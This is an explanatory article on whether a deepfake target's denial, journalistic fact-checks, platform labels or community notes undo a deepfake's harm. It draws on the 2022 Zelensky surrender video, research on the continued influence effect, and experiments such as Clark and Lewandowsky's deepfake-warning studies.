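# Do denials by the impersonated person undo the effects of a deepfake?

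## What a deepfake, a denial and a correction are

A deepfake is a video, sound recording or image made or altered with artificial intelligence so that a real person seems to say or do something they never did. The impersonated person usually responds with a denial, a public statement that the material is fake. Journalists may correct the deepfake with a fact-check, the platform may label it, and on some platforms users can write a note beneath it. Researchers disagree about how much of the damage these responses repair.

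The best-known case comes from the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 16 March 2022, hackers broke into the television channel Ukraine 24 and ran news ticker messages in President Volodymyr Zelensky's name urging Ukrainians to give up their weapons. They also used the ticker to claim that Zelensky had fled Kyiv, according to the *Russian War Report* (2022) from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). The same day, a deepfake video of Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender, about a minute long, appeared on the station's website and on social media. One copy on Twitter drew more than 120,000 views, as Holroyd and Olorunselu (2022) reported in *Deepfake Zelenskyy surrender video is the 'first intentionally used' in Ukraine war*.

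Minutes after the station posted about the hack, Zelensky put a video on Facebook in which he called the fake a childish provocation, according to a *Wired* article that Mind Matters (2022) quotes. He also answered on Instagram and Telegram. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter took the deepfake down, and Ukrainians ridiculed it.

The episode is a weak test of whether a quick denial works, because the fake had so little effect to undo. Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022) reported that the lip movements were passable, but the accent was off and viewers soon noticed that the head and voice did not seem authentic. Hetzner and Kahn (2022), in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake*, wrote that it fooled no one. The psychologists Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency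 warnings*, call it a "near miss" for the same reason. Ukraine's Land Forces had also warned on Facebook on 2 March that citizens might see their president announce a capitulation. The denial was therefore combined with an advance warning, a statement from the hacked station, removal by three platforms and a clip that looked wrong to begin with. John Scott-Railton of the Citizen Lab, a research group that studies digital threats, told Hetzner and Kahn that the deepfake was unconvincing and that Zelensky "could reply fast". Either fact might explain why the deepfake failed, and none of these writers surveyed both Ukrainians who had seen the clip and Ukrainians who had not.

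### Fakes and corrections

Definitions of "deepfake" vary, as Twomey, Ching and colleagues (2023) note in *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?*, and the European Union's legal definition is broad. The EU's AI Act, whose labelling duties have applied since 2 August 2026, covers AI content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) include a misleading AI image of a product on its packaging and a realistic avatar of somebody who could plausibly exist. The question of denials arises only for deepfakes that use a real person's face or voice, since a product or an invented person can't deny anything.

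A cheapfake is a misleading video made with ordinary editing, such as cutting or slowing, rather than AI. *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, by Paris and Donovan, coined the term and also applied it to lookalikes and relabelled footage. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* entry gives the stock example, a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi slowed down to make her seem drunk. Denying a cheapfake is harder in one respect, because the target really was filmed and has to explain the editing, whereas the target of a deepfake can truthfully say "I never said that". Platform rules have sometimes also distinguished AI from ordinary editing. In 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, looped to suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta, which owns Facebook, left it up, and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation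 decisions, agreed that it broke no rule, because nobody had altered it with AI (Meta, *Labeling AI Content*).

Zelensky's denial was true, but a politician whom a hidden camera really caught taking a bribe can use the same words, and in either case the audience has only the speaker's word. The person who can issue the denial is also not always the one with the most at stake. In October 2026 the American fact-checking site Lead Stories examined a video of a man claiming to be a former student of James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for a US Senate seat. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reports that the real Zyon Lewis said the man was not him. Only Lewis could make that denial, although Talarico was the better-known name.

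A fact-check is a refutation by a journalist or an independent organisation that gives reasons or evidence. When 13News Now, an American local news outlet, checked the Zelensky clip, it used a video-forensics tool and a reverse image search, and it also listed Zelensky among its sources. Lead Stories likewise put Lewis's denial in its headline. Outside experiments, readers often see a denial and a fact-check together, so a reader who changes their mind may have trusted the person, the evidence or both. Experiments can test the two separately, but most have tested fact-checks, labels and warnings, and few have tested the impersonated person's own denial.

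A platform label is a short notice, such as "AI-generated" or "false", that a platform attaches to a post. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes labels about how the content was made from labels about the harm it may do. A reader who sees "AI-generated" learns only how the content was made. Meta's "High Risk AI" label combines the two, and the Oversight Board (2026) overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deceptive post without it. EU law requires people and organisations that use AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that themselves. The Commission exempts private use, and it does not hold a platform responsible for the disclosure if the platform merely passes the content on. If a propagandist ignores the law, any labelling is therefore left to the platform.

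Users write and rate a community note, which then appears under the post. On X a note becomes public once enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* page similarly says that people who have disagreed in their past ratings must agree on the note. Meta's notes can have at most 500 characters, must link to a source and do not limit how far the post can spread. In the United States, Meta has replaced its third-party fact-checking programme with these notes.

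"Correction" is the general word for a true denial, a fact-check, a platform label or a community note.

### Three things a fake can change

Suppose a deepfake shows a mayor admitting to taking a bribe. A viewer may come to believe that the recording is genuine, may come to believe that the mayor took the bribe, and may think worse of the mayor. These three effects tend to occur together when the viewer first sees the fake, but one can be reversed without the others.

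The Commission's guidelines distinguish authenticity (whether the content is what it purports to be) from truthfulness (whether what it represents is correct). In a case from September 2026, a video showed US Vice President JD Vance asking for "another chance" and saying that "things are bad". Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found that the video was made with AI but that Vance did ask for "another chance" at a summit. A careful reader of the verdict would rightly stop believing that the recording was real but still believe that Vance had asked for "another chance".

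In the mayor's case, the same pattern is an error. A viewer can accept that the video is fake and still feel that the accusation must have some truth to it, perhaps because it fits what they already thought. This is an example of what psychologists call the continued influence effect, in which information continues to shape people's judgements after they have been told, and accept, that it is false. Clark and Lewandowsky tested for this by asking participants separately whether a man in a video was guilty of a crime and whether the video was a deepfake. Their correction was a warning before the video, and the man made no denial.

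A viewer's opinion of the person can last even longer, since it need not rest on any particular fact. A label is especially likely to leave that opinion unchanged. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) applies only partly to deepfakes, because its experiment used written messages. An argument in a written message can be sound whoever or whatever wrote it, whereas a fabricated confession leaves viewers with no argument to weigh once they know it is fake.

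Studies measure different effects of deepfakes. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies. Some measured whether participants found a clip accurate or credible, others measured attitudes towards the politician and the politician's party, and others measured whether participants would share the clip. A correction may therefore sharply lower a clip's credibility in one experiment while the politician's ratings barely recover in another, and both results may be right.

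### The share undone

To compare remedies one needs a common measure. The share undone is the part of a fake's effect that a correction removes:

share undone = (effect without correction − effect with correction) ÷ effect without correction

Each effect is measured as a difference from people who never saw the fake. The example below uses invented figures to apply the formula to the mayor, with a denial as the correction.

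| | Never saw the fake | Saw the fake | Saw the fake and the denial | Share undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think the recording is genuine | 0% | 50% | 5% | 90% |
| Think the mayor took a bribe | 10% | 40% | 22% | 60% |
| Average opinion of the mayor (0 to 100) | 60 | 40 | 45 | 25% |

In the bottom row, the fake lowers the mayor's score by 20 points. Among viewers who also see the denial, the score is 15 points below the baseline, so the denial undoes a quarter of the damage. A researcher who asked only whether people believed the recording would conclude that the denial had nearly solved the problem.

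The baseline group shows how much of the damage the denial repaired. Without it, a researcher would know only that the denial raised the mayor's rating from 40 to 45. That is a complete repair if people who never saw the fake would also have rated the mayor at 45, but most of the damage remains if they would have given a rating of 60. Clark and Lewandowsky criticize earlier studies of deepfake warnings for lacking such a group and comparing only warned and unwarned viewers of the same fake. A baseline group is tricky to design because people who have seen no recording cannot judge whether it is genuine (the zero in the top row is true by definition). In their first two experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky showed the control group a version of the scene, set in a bar, in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

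The share undone can fall outside the range of 0 to 100 per cent. If sympathy for a wronged mayor lifts the rating to 62, the share is 110 per cent, and if the denial irritates people and the rating drops to 38, the share is negative. The measure also becomes useless when the fake had almost no effect. If the clip had moved the mayor's rating from 60 to 59, one point of sampling error in the group that saw the denial could move the share undone from 0 to 100 per cent. The Zelensky video probably had so little effect that a survey, had anyone run one, would have struggled to measure the share undone.

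### The steps a denial must pass

For a denial to repair an opinion, someone has to make it, it has to reach people who saw the fake, and they have to believe it and then revise what they think of the person impersonated.

None of the four main views on corrections depends on whether the impersonated person speaks up at all, which is rarely in doubt for a president. Zelensky had his own channels and the world's press. Most people have neither, and some may learn of a fake late or keep quiet to avoid drawing attention to it. In the 2022 report that Michigan Public carried, Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness told NPR, the American public radio network, that such a video may be harder to challenge directly in other parts of the world.

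Reach is the share of the fake's viewers who also see the correction. Some people think corrections fail mainly because they reach too few people, too late. Even Zelensky's denial had gaps in reach. Accounts on VKontakte, a Russian social network, amplified the surrender message, and Russia had by then banned Instagram, one of the places where he posted his denial.

People who hear a denial may not believe it. Some people worry that false denials have made true ones less credible. They are concerned about the liar's dividend, the benefit someone gains by falsely calling a genuine recording fake. Once guilty people routinely say "that's a deepfake", innocent people who say it sound like them. Some people doubted Zelensky's denial for a simpler reason. DFRLab noted that some commenters in Russia supposed he had uploaded the surrender video himself in desperation and then backtracked, so they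 took his denial for a change of mind.

Those who think the harm outlasts the correction expect the correction to fail at the revision step, for reasons associated with the continued influence effect. Researchers who think a clear correction repairs most of the damage disagree about this step. They expect people who receive and understand a good refutation to update their judgement, though they can accept that many viewers never receive one.

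The losses at each step multiply. Suppose 1,000 people see the fake of the mayor and all think equally worse of the mayor. The denial reaches 400 of them, 300 of those believe it, and 200 of those return fully to their earlier opinion. The denial has undone 20 per cent of the fake's effect across all viewers. If an experimenter showed the denial to every participant and they responded at the same rates, the figure would be 50 per cent.

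## The view that a clear correction repairs most of the damage

On the most hopeful view of corrections, a typical deepfake does only modest harm to the impersonated person and a clear refutation removes most of it, so little harm remains. In a large American experiment, a fake scandal video lowered Senator Elizabeth Warren's rating by about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale. If a correction undid 80 per cent of that drop (a rate invented for illustration), her rating would end up less than one point lower.

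Experiments on the harm of deepfakes often leave out corrections, so the evidence that the harm is modest and the evidence that corrections repair most of it come largely from different researchers. Viorela Dan's experiment gives the best support for the claim about repair, but its fake videos did more harm than someone who thinks the harm is modest would expect.

### How much harm there is to undo

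Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested whether a fake video deceives people more than the same lie told in other ways. In autumn 2020 they showed a nationally representative sample of Americans (5,750 people in the preprint, 5,724 in the published version) a social media feed of real stories about the Democratic presidential primary. They added one more item to most participants' feeds. Some saw a deepfake of Elizabeth Warren in one of several invented scandals, scripted to sound like remarks caught on an open microphone. The researchers made these deepfakes with industry partners, using a professional impersonator's performances. Other participants heard the audio, read a headline or watched a skit that made the impersonation obvious. Another group saw a real attack advertisement against Warren, and a control group saw only the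 real stories.

The table compares the preprint's figures, as quoted by Nieman Lab, a site that covers journalism, with the later ones in Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. "Believed" means that a participant was more confident that the item was real than that it was fake. The falls for audio and text were calculated by subtraction, using the gaps between formats that the preprint reports.

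| Version of the scandal | Believed it (preprint) | Believed it (published) | Fall in Warren's rating (preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake video | 47% | 42% | 4.5 points |
| Fake audio | 48% | 44% | about 1.9 points |
| Text headline | 43% | 42% | about 1.6 points |
| Obvious skit | 30% | not given | not given |

Fewer than half of the participants believed any version, and the video convinced no more of them than the audio or headline did. Thirty per cent took an obvious impersonation for the real Warren, so some of this belief has little to do with technology.

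The fall in Warren's rating is the better measure of harm. The preprint's test statistic implies a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 8 points. The deepfakes did not turn people against Warren significantly more than the attack advertisement did. This comparison is the best argument that the harm was modest, since campaigns have run such advertisements for decades and candidates survive them.

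The claim that video hurts no more than text is weaker. By the preprint's estimates, the deepfake lowered Warren's rating by nearly three points more than the headline did, about two thirds of the deepfake's total effect. Barari and colleagues treat that gap as null because it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06), but a result this close to significance is poor evidence that the two formats do equal harm.

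The same participants then tried to tell which of eight news clips were real and which were deepfakes, and on average they got 55 per cent right, according to the preprint. Only 21 per cent recognised a deepfake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about an opponent's tax plan, but 89 per cent recognised one in which Donald Trump resigned shortly before the election. Christopher Lucas, one of the researchers, concludes that the more controversial the event in a deepfake, the less people believe it, which limits its power to cause a scandal.

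If that is right, there is an inherent limit to the damage deepfakes can do. But the Trump clip may not be representative of other scandals. A president's resignation would be on every news channel within minutes, so viewers who had heard nothing about it had a strong reason to disbelieve the video. They would not have that reason to doubt a video of a bribe taken in private, because they wouldn't expect to have heard about it already.

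Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) found similarly uneven harm with much cruder fakes. For *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, they asked a first-year undergraduate to make political deepfakes quickly with easily available online tools. The fakes told invented but plausible stories that would damage two Irish politicians, Simon Harris, then deputy prime minister, and Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader. The 443 participants each read or watched a true story about Micheál Martin, the prime minister, then one of the fake stories, then a true story about the other politician. The fake came as text, as synthetic audio or as video with a headline and text. After each story, participants said whether they remembered the event, what they thought of the politician and whether they would vote for them.

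Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that 6 per cent of participants "remembered" the invented event after reading about it, 14 per cent after hearing the audio or watching the ordinary video, and 25 per cent after watching a better-looking video that the student made with a paid service. Willingness to vote for Harris fell by 23 per cent with the paid-service video and by 31 per cent with the audio, though Murphy and colleagues' own abstract gives the largest fall as 20 per cent. None of the fakes about McDonald changed voting intentions.

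The audio's apparent lead over the video is weak evidence, because 443 people were spread over two stories and at least three formats, leaving fewer than 75 in the average group. The contrast between Harris and McDonald matters more for the hopeful view, because it suggests that many fakes fail for reasons unrelated to a correction. When asked, between 76 and 78 per cent of participants identified the fake story as fake, although 33 per cent also rejected the true story about Martin.

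Several of the same researchers had reviewed the earlier literature, searching for experiments and surveys up to April 2024 (Ching and colleagues). Only six of the 22 papers they found compared deepfakes with another kind of misinformation. Two of the six found that deepfakes were no more likely to create false memories, and two found that they were no more credible. In the other two, participants rated a message as more vivid and credible when it came as a deepfake. The reviewers conclude that there has been far more speculation about the harm deepfakes do than research on it.

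That conclusion is fair, but it leaves open how large the harm is. Only four of the 20 experiments in the review tested the quality of their deepfake by checking how believable it was. Without that check, a finding of no effect may only mean that the deepfake was bad. None of the 22 studies examined whether a deepfake's technical quality changes its effect, which is the most important open question as the tools improve.

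Outside the laboratory, small audiences also limit the harm. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) reports that deepfake posts drew fewer views than other posts among accounts of every political leaning, and that harmful deepfakes accounted for about 0.1 per cent of all views on X. This is reassuring about the election as a whole, but less so for a candidate targeted by one of the rare deepfakes that spread widely.

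### Fakes from newer generators

Much of this evidence comes from outdated tools. The Warren videos are from 2020. The studies in Ching and colleagues' review used clips from YouTube, videos from an art installation by Canny AI, face-swapping software and, in one case, Tacotron 2, an early speech synthesiser. The Irish student's tools were more recent, and the paid service produced more false memories than the ordinary video (25 against 14 per cent). The groups were small, so the exact difference is uncertain, but it suggests that better fakes do more harm.

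Recent tests strongly suggest that people struggle to recognise generated video. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 18 real clips and 18 clips from Google's Veo 3 and two other generators. They recognised only 43 per cent of the videos generated from a written description, which is worse than guessing, but 79 per cent of those animated from a still image. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) describes a similar test in which 20 reviewers recognised 45.1 per cent of clips from the commercial generator Kling and 40.7 per cent of those from Seedance 2.0, and wrongly called 22.8 per cent of the real videos generated.

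*You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) recorded brain activity and eye movements to test whether people unconsciously recognise deepfakes. It found no significant difference between responses to real videos and to high-quality deepfakes, although videos of look-alikes did produce distinct responses.

All three experiments measured detection, and a viewer who fails to detect a fake may still think no worse of the person in it. Amacher, Banner and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Generated Media on Election Security*, came closer to measuring harm. They asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional federal housing measure, showed each a short video arguing for or against it, and then asked again. Some videos showed a real speaker, and the rest were synthetic versions students had made with publicly available tools. The synthetic speakers changed opinions about as much as the real ones.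 Even after the researchers said that the video might be AI-generated, only 16.4 per cent of those who had watched a synthetic one identified it as synthetic.

Amacher and colleagues had no group that watched nothing, so they could not measure how much either kind of video moved opinion. They also tested arguments about housing, which put no speaker's reputation at risk. Still, if viewers treat a synthetic speaker like a real one, a fabricated scandal today may hurt about as much as genuine footage of the same scandal, at least until someone refutes it.

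Those who think the harm is modest can reasonably reply that a headline has no stiff lips or odd lighting to give it away, yet in the Warren experiment it convinced only 42 per cent of readers. If people judge a scandal mainly by whether it sounds plausible, a flawless video should be little more convincing than a flawless headline. This reply is weaker for pictures that do harm without making a plausible claim. *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* reports an American experiment in which 1,904 people saw a mock social media feed with sexually explicit, private or neutral images of a politician. The explicit images lowered participants' view of the politician's trustworthiness, competence and leadership, and their willingness to vote for him or her. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the images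 hurt male politicians more than female ones.

The politician in that experiment was fictitious, so participants had no earlier opinion of the person. Warren was a well-known senator who had run for president earlier that year, so many participants probably already had an opinion of her. The modest figure for Warren may therefore apply better to well-known national politicians than to local officials or private citizens, whom a stranger might have seen only in one video.

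### How much of the harm a fact-check removes

If new generators make fakes more harmful, the hopeful view depends more heavily on corrections working. Decades of research on written misinformation are broadly encouraging. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) summarises work in which fact-checks and warning labels typically reduce belief in a false claim and the intention to share it, though the effects are sometimes modest and may not last. Adding an explanation can make a fact-check more effective, so the clarity of a refutation can affect how much of the harm it repairs.

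General lessons about deepfakes help much less than fact-checks. Barari and colleagues gave some participants brief information about the technology, and it weakened the deepfakes' effects only sometimes and only slightly. A fact-check identifies the false recording, but viewers given only a general lesson have to work out which recording is false, and recent generators have made that very hard.

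In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested a fact-check of deepfakes with 2,085 participants. The fakes accused an innocent politician of a sex scandal, a corruption scandal or prejudice. Each accusation came as a deepfake, a cheapfake or text alone. Using several accusations was sensible because a single clip may succeed or fail for reasons peculiar to it, as the Irish fakes about Harris and McDonald did. Dan measured attitudes to the politician, emotions and voting intentions.

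The fake videos did substantial damage on these measures, and it made no difference whether AI or ordinary editing had produced them. The text fakes did no such damage. Dan then found that a journalistic fact-check "substantially reduced and even eliminated" the harm from the videos. This suggests that newsrooms can refute a deepfake as well as a misleadingly cut clip, despite the common fear that AI video would be harder to debunk than older forms of deception.

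Dan's finding also shows a tension between the two claims in the hopeful view. Barari and colleagues found that a headline deceived people as effectively as a video and treated the two as equally damaging, whereas Dan found harm only from video. Anyone who cites Dan as evidence that fact-checks work should therefore accept that a fake video can harm a politician whom nobody defends. The near-significant gap between video and text in the Warren preprint is more consistent with Dan's result than with the claim that all formats are alike.

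Dan's abstract describes the repair in words and gives no effect sizes, so nobody can calculate from it what share of the damage was undone. "Eliminated" would mean about 100 per cent, while "substantially reduced" could mean 60 per cent or 90 per cent.

Even "eliminated" needs some caution. Researchers commonly use the word when the remaining difference from a control group is no longer statistically significant, and an experiment can easily miss a small difference. Suppose Barari and colleagues had added a group of similar size that also read a fact-check, and that the fact-check had undone exactly half of Warren's 4.5-point loss. The remaining 2.3 points would have been only about 1.4 standard errors from zero, which is not statistically significant, so they could have reported that the fact-check eliminated the harm when it had undone only half. The problem is smaller for Dan, whose videos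 did substantial damage, because half of a large loss is easier to detect.

However, according to Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations*, Michael Hameleers and colleagues found that fact-checks did not undo all of the reputational harm from deepfakes.

The Irish study adds some support for Dan. Researchers who deceive participants have to tell them the truth afterwards, and this debriefing is in effect a correction. A week later, 300 participants took part in a follow-up that showed them both fake stories, one of which they had already seen. Murphy and colleagues found no lasting measurable change in participants' beliefs or memories, so the false memories and the damage to Harris seem to have gone. Between 86 and 92 per cent of participants correctly identified the fake story, depending on whether they had seen it before.

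That debriefing was a stronger correction than any newspaper or platform can offer, because the people who invented the story admitted making it up, which left participants no reason to suspect that some of it was true. The study is good evidence that the effects of a short exposure to a fake need not be permanent. It is weaker evidence about fact-checks, because their readers have to trust someone who was not there when the fake was made.

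### Labels and memory

A correction can also fail because people remember a politician's shocking remark but forget the notice that it was fake. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*, tested this with 204 people, many of them psychology students. Each participant watched 51 clips of President Biden, lasting 2 to 14 seconds, with a label beneath each that read either "actual video" or "Deepfake". The invented statements ranged from the plausible, such as a call for Americans to wear masks until at least 2023, to a proposal to give the White House a more politically correct name.

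Later in the same session, participants read the statements again and tried to recall how each had been labelled. They were right about 93.8 per cent of the deepfakes and 84.2 per cent of the real clips. They were therefore more likely to remember a real statement as fake than the reverse, and that error does not leave the impersonated person blamed for a fabricated statement. Participants who liked Biden less remembered the deepfakes somewhat better, and Tenhundfeld and colleagues suggest that people look more carefully at speakers they distrust.

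These figures give weaker support for labels than they appear to, because the experiment had no group that saw the clips without them. Some statements were so outlandish that many people would have called them fake without help. Participants who found the invented statements more believable were also worse at recalling which ones were fake, so viewers may be most likely to forget a label when they most need it. The deepfakes were also poor by current standards. The researchers animated still photographs, ran the lines through a phone app that imitates Biden's voice, and shrank every clip to 256 by 256 pixels.

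The experiment's central result concerns memory for which clips were fake, rather than opinion. In the case of the mayor accused of bribery, this corresponds to the question of whether the recording is genuine. Tenhundfeld and colleagues also asked participants before and after the clips how much they liked Biden, on a seven-point scale, and the average barely moved (from 3.68 to 3.77, not a significant change). The labels might have protected Biden's reputation, but it might equally be that the deepfakes would have done no harm without labels, or that 24 real clips of Biden offset 27 invented ones. Without an unlabelled group, we can't tell which explanation is right or calculate what share of any damage the labels undid.

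Dan, and Tenhundfeld and colleagues, showed their participants the correction, whereas many people who see a deepfake online never see one. None of the corrections came from the impersonated politician. Dan used a journalistic fact-check, the Irish participants heard the truth from the researchers who had deceived them, and the Biden clips carried a line of text. A politician has an obvious motive to call a damaging recording fake, whether or not it is, and these experiments did not measure how much that motive weakens a true denial.

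## The view that the damage outlasts the correction

On this view, viewers may keep judging the impersonated person harshly even after a fact-check or label convinces them that the recording is fake. If so, faster fact-checks and more prominent labels could have only a limited effect, because they tell viewers that the recording is false, which these viewers already know.

Much of the support for this view comes from psychology experiments on written news reports, which began decades before deepfakes existed.

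### The continued influence effect

In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert, participants read a report that first blamed a fictitious warehouse fire on carelessly stored flammable materials and later retracted that explanation. As *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* recounts, participants acknowledged the retraction but still relied on the original explanation when they answered questions about the fire.

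*Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the standard version of the test, which needs three groups. One reads the false cause and then a correction, another reads only the false cause, and the third never reads it. These groups make it possible to calculate what share of the false cause's effect the correction undoes. The correction typically makes people rely less on the false cause, but they often still rely on it more than people who never read it. Forgetting the correction can't be the whole explanation, because *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* notes that the effect persists in people who demonstrably remember it.

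One explanation for this is that people understand events as a chain of causes, and a correction can remove a link without replacing it. Readers told that the flammable materials did not start the fire are left without a cause, so they fall back on the flammable materials. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a review of the research, adds that this is most likely when the correction offers no other cause. A report that blamed arson instead would provide one.

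On a rival account, the false detail and its correction are separate memories, and a question about the fire may bring back only the detail. If so, linking the two should help. In *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, readers relied less on a retracted detail and recalled the retraction better when the researchers explicitly reminded them of the detail. This is evidence against some psychologists' earlier fear that repeating a falsehood to correct it would make it more familiar and so more believable. It also suggests that a fact-check can safely describe what a deepfake showed.

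The effect extends to blame. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes a typical test in which participants read that dead fish forced a waterworks to shut and that a company had disposed of toxic chemicals in the water. They then read that no evidence incriminated the company and that it had complied with all standards. Many still agree that the company should take responsibility. The paper supports the first account, attributing the error to how people update their picture of the event.

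Both accounts concern what people think happened, but a false claim can also affect their attitudes. In three experiments that the political scientist Emily Thorson reported in *Belief Echoes* (2016), negative political information continued to shape people's attitudes after a correction had effectively discredited it. Thorson calls these lingering effects "belief echoes". They appeared even when the correction came immediately.

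An echo can arise automatically or through deliberate reasoning. One viewer of the mayor's faked confession might keep a vague distaste for the mayor without knowing why, while another might reason that nobody would fake a confession to bribery unless the mayor already had a reputation for corruption.

Studies of false allegations against individuals, however, have had mixed results. According to *Did he or didn't he?*, some found that a retracted allegation went on affecting people's impressions of the accused and others did not. The paper suggests that, to have this lasting effect, an allegation may need to fit with what else people know. Many of these experiments give participants a list of unrelated things that a person did, so removing one leaves nothing unexplained. An allegation that explains an event is harder to correct. A scandal deepfake usually accuses someone of a specific act,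 so it may be one of the harder falsehoods to correct.

### A warning before a faked confession

Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether the effect carries over to deepfakes. Their warning appeared to come from a social media platform, so it resembles a prominent platform label more than a fact-check or a denial.

For their first two experiments, the researchers invented a local government official, John Carter. In the video, a hidden camera seems to catch him in a bar admitting that he took a bribe. They filmed an actor playing Carter, then made a deepfake of the same one-minute scene by swapping in another actor's face. Participants rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime on a scale from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). The midpoint was "impossible to say", the sensible answer for anyone without evidence.

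Experiment 1, in November 2022, had 175 American participants. Before watching the deepfake, 75 read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". The other 100 watched the control clip, in which the confession was inaudible. The warned group gave Carter an average guilt rating of 0.87, against −0.40 in the control group. In the warned group, 53 per cent called him guilty and gave the video as a reason, compared with 12 per cent of the control group. Only 13 per cent of the warned group gave the warning as their sole reason for not finding him guilty.

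The warned group also rated Carter less suitable for a public position than the control group did, averaging 1.45 against 0.13 on a scale where higher numbers mean less suitable. This is the closest the three experiments came to measuring reputation. But because no group saw the deepfake without a warning, it is unclear how much worse his reputation would have been without one.

Experiment 2 filled that gap in April 2023 with 275 Americans in seven groups. Some saw the deepfake and others saw the real footage of the actor. Each video came with no warning, the specific warning from Experiment 1, or a general warning that asked viewers to be aware that deepfakes exist. The last column of the table is calculated from the average ratings.

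| What participants saw | Average guilt rating | Called Carter guilty because of the video | Part of the video's effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control clip, confession drowned out | −0.29 | 10.4% | |
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% | |
| Deepfake, general warning | 0.73 | 62.5% | 58% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1% | 63% |
| Real video, no warning | 2.18 | 89.7% | |
| Real video, general warning | 1.49 | 82.1% | 28% |
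| Real video, specific (false) warning | 1.29 | 65.8% | 36% |

Without a warning, the deepfake raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points, from −0.29 in the control group to 2.14. After the specific warning, the rating was 0.62, still 0.91 points above the control group. The warning therefore removed about 63 per cent of the deepfake's effect.

That figure is imprecise, because only 34 people saw the deepfake with the specific warning. Judging from the published test statistic, the remaining effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.6 points, so the warning may have undone as little as a third of the effect or as much as nine tenths. The figure also depends on the measure, and is 52 per cent if we count the people who called Carter guilty because of the video.

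The general warning did not convince people that the video was a deepfake (they rated that question 0.18, against 0.27 with no warning), but it lowered the guilt rating almost as much as the specific warning did. People apparently became more cautious about convicting Carter. Clark and Lewandowsky suspect that the warning made people distrust video in general, and they advise against general warnings because people would then also distrust real footage.

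### People who knew the video was fake

Some of the deepfake's effect might have remained only because some participants disbelieved the warning, so the researchers looked separately at those who said, after watching, that the video was a deepfake. There were 47 of them in Experiment 2, across the two groups that saw the deepfake with a warning. They rated Carter's guilt at 0.43, still above the control group (p = 0.036), and 45 per cent of them called him guilty based on the video. By the same calculation as before, about 30 per cent of the effect remained among these people, even though they knew the video was fake.

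"Accepted the warning" slightly overstates what this group did. Of the 28 people in Experiment 2 who saw the deepfake with the specific warning and concluded that it was fake, only 12 mentioned the warning when they explained why, while 20 mentioned something in the video, such as a visual defect. If people judge by what they can see, a warning may convince fewer of them when the deepfake has no visible flaws.

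The groups that saw real footage with a false warning fit this pattern. In Experiment 2, the false warning made people lean towards thinking the real video was fake (0.97, against −0.18 with the general warning). It also removed about 36 per cent of the confession's effect on the guilt rating, compared with 63 per cent when the same words accompanied an actual deepfake. Because a false label can also protect a guilty person, Clark and Lewandowsky urge platforms to be certain before they flag anything.

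Experiment 3, in September 2024, tested a newer kind of fake on 223 people in Britain. The researchers trained a video generator on a three-minute recording of an actor telling an unrelated story, then used it to make a two-minute clip in which the actor, as the vegan influencer Amelia Palmer, confesses to her followers that someone saw her eating meat. Other participants watched a real video of the actor performing the same script. Everyone then rated whether Palmer "was seen eating a burger".

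Without a warning, 87.5 per cent of those who saw the deepfake believed it because of the video, slightly more than the 83.3 per cent who believed the real performance. With the specific warning, 56 per cent did. Thirty of the 50 people given that warning said the video was a deepfake, but half of them still relied on it to conclude that Palmer had eaten the burger. With the false warning on the real performance, the average rating fell from 2.00 to 1.56, which was not statistically significant, and people were no more inclined to call the performance fake.

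No group in Experiment 3 saw a version with the confession obscured, so the share of the effect that the warning undid cannot be calculated. Instead, the researchers compared the warned group's average of 1.04 with the midpoint of the scale. This assumes that people who knew nothing would answer "impossible to say", but some might find it quite likely that a vegan influencer had eaten a burger.

### Whether participants were judging or playing along

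A critic could object that the people in these studies were invented. Participants read about an official, watched a deepfake of him and then had to say whether he was guilty. They had nothing else to go on and may have answered as they would a question about the plot of a film. Clark and Lewandowsky reply that people readily make moral judgements about fictional characters, and that few viewers think a film villain is innocent just because the film is fiction.

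That is a good defence of using invented people in experiments, but it also supports the critic. Viewers judge a film's villain guilty while knowing that the events are fictional. Participants may have judged Carter guilty in the same way, which would be weak evidence of how they would treat a flagged video of their own mayor.

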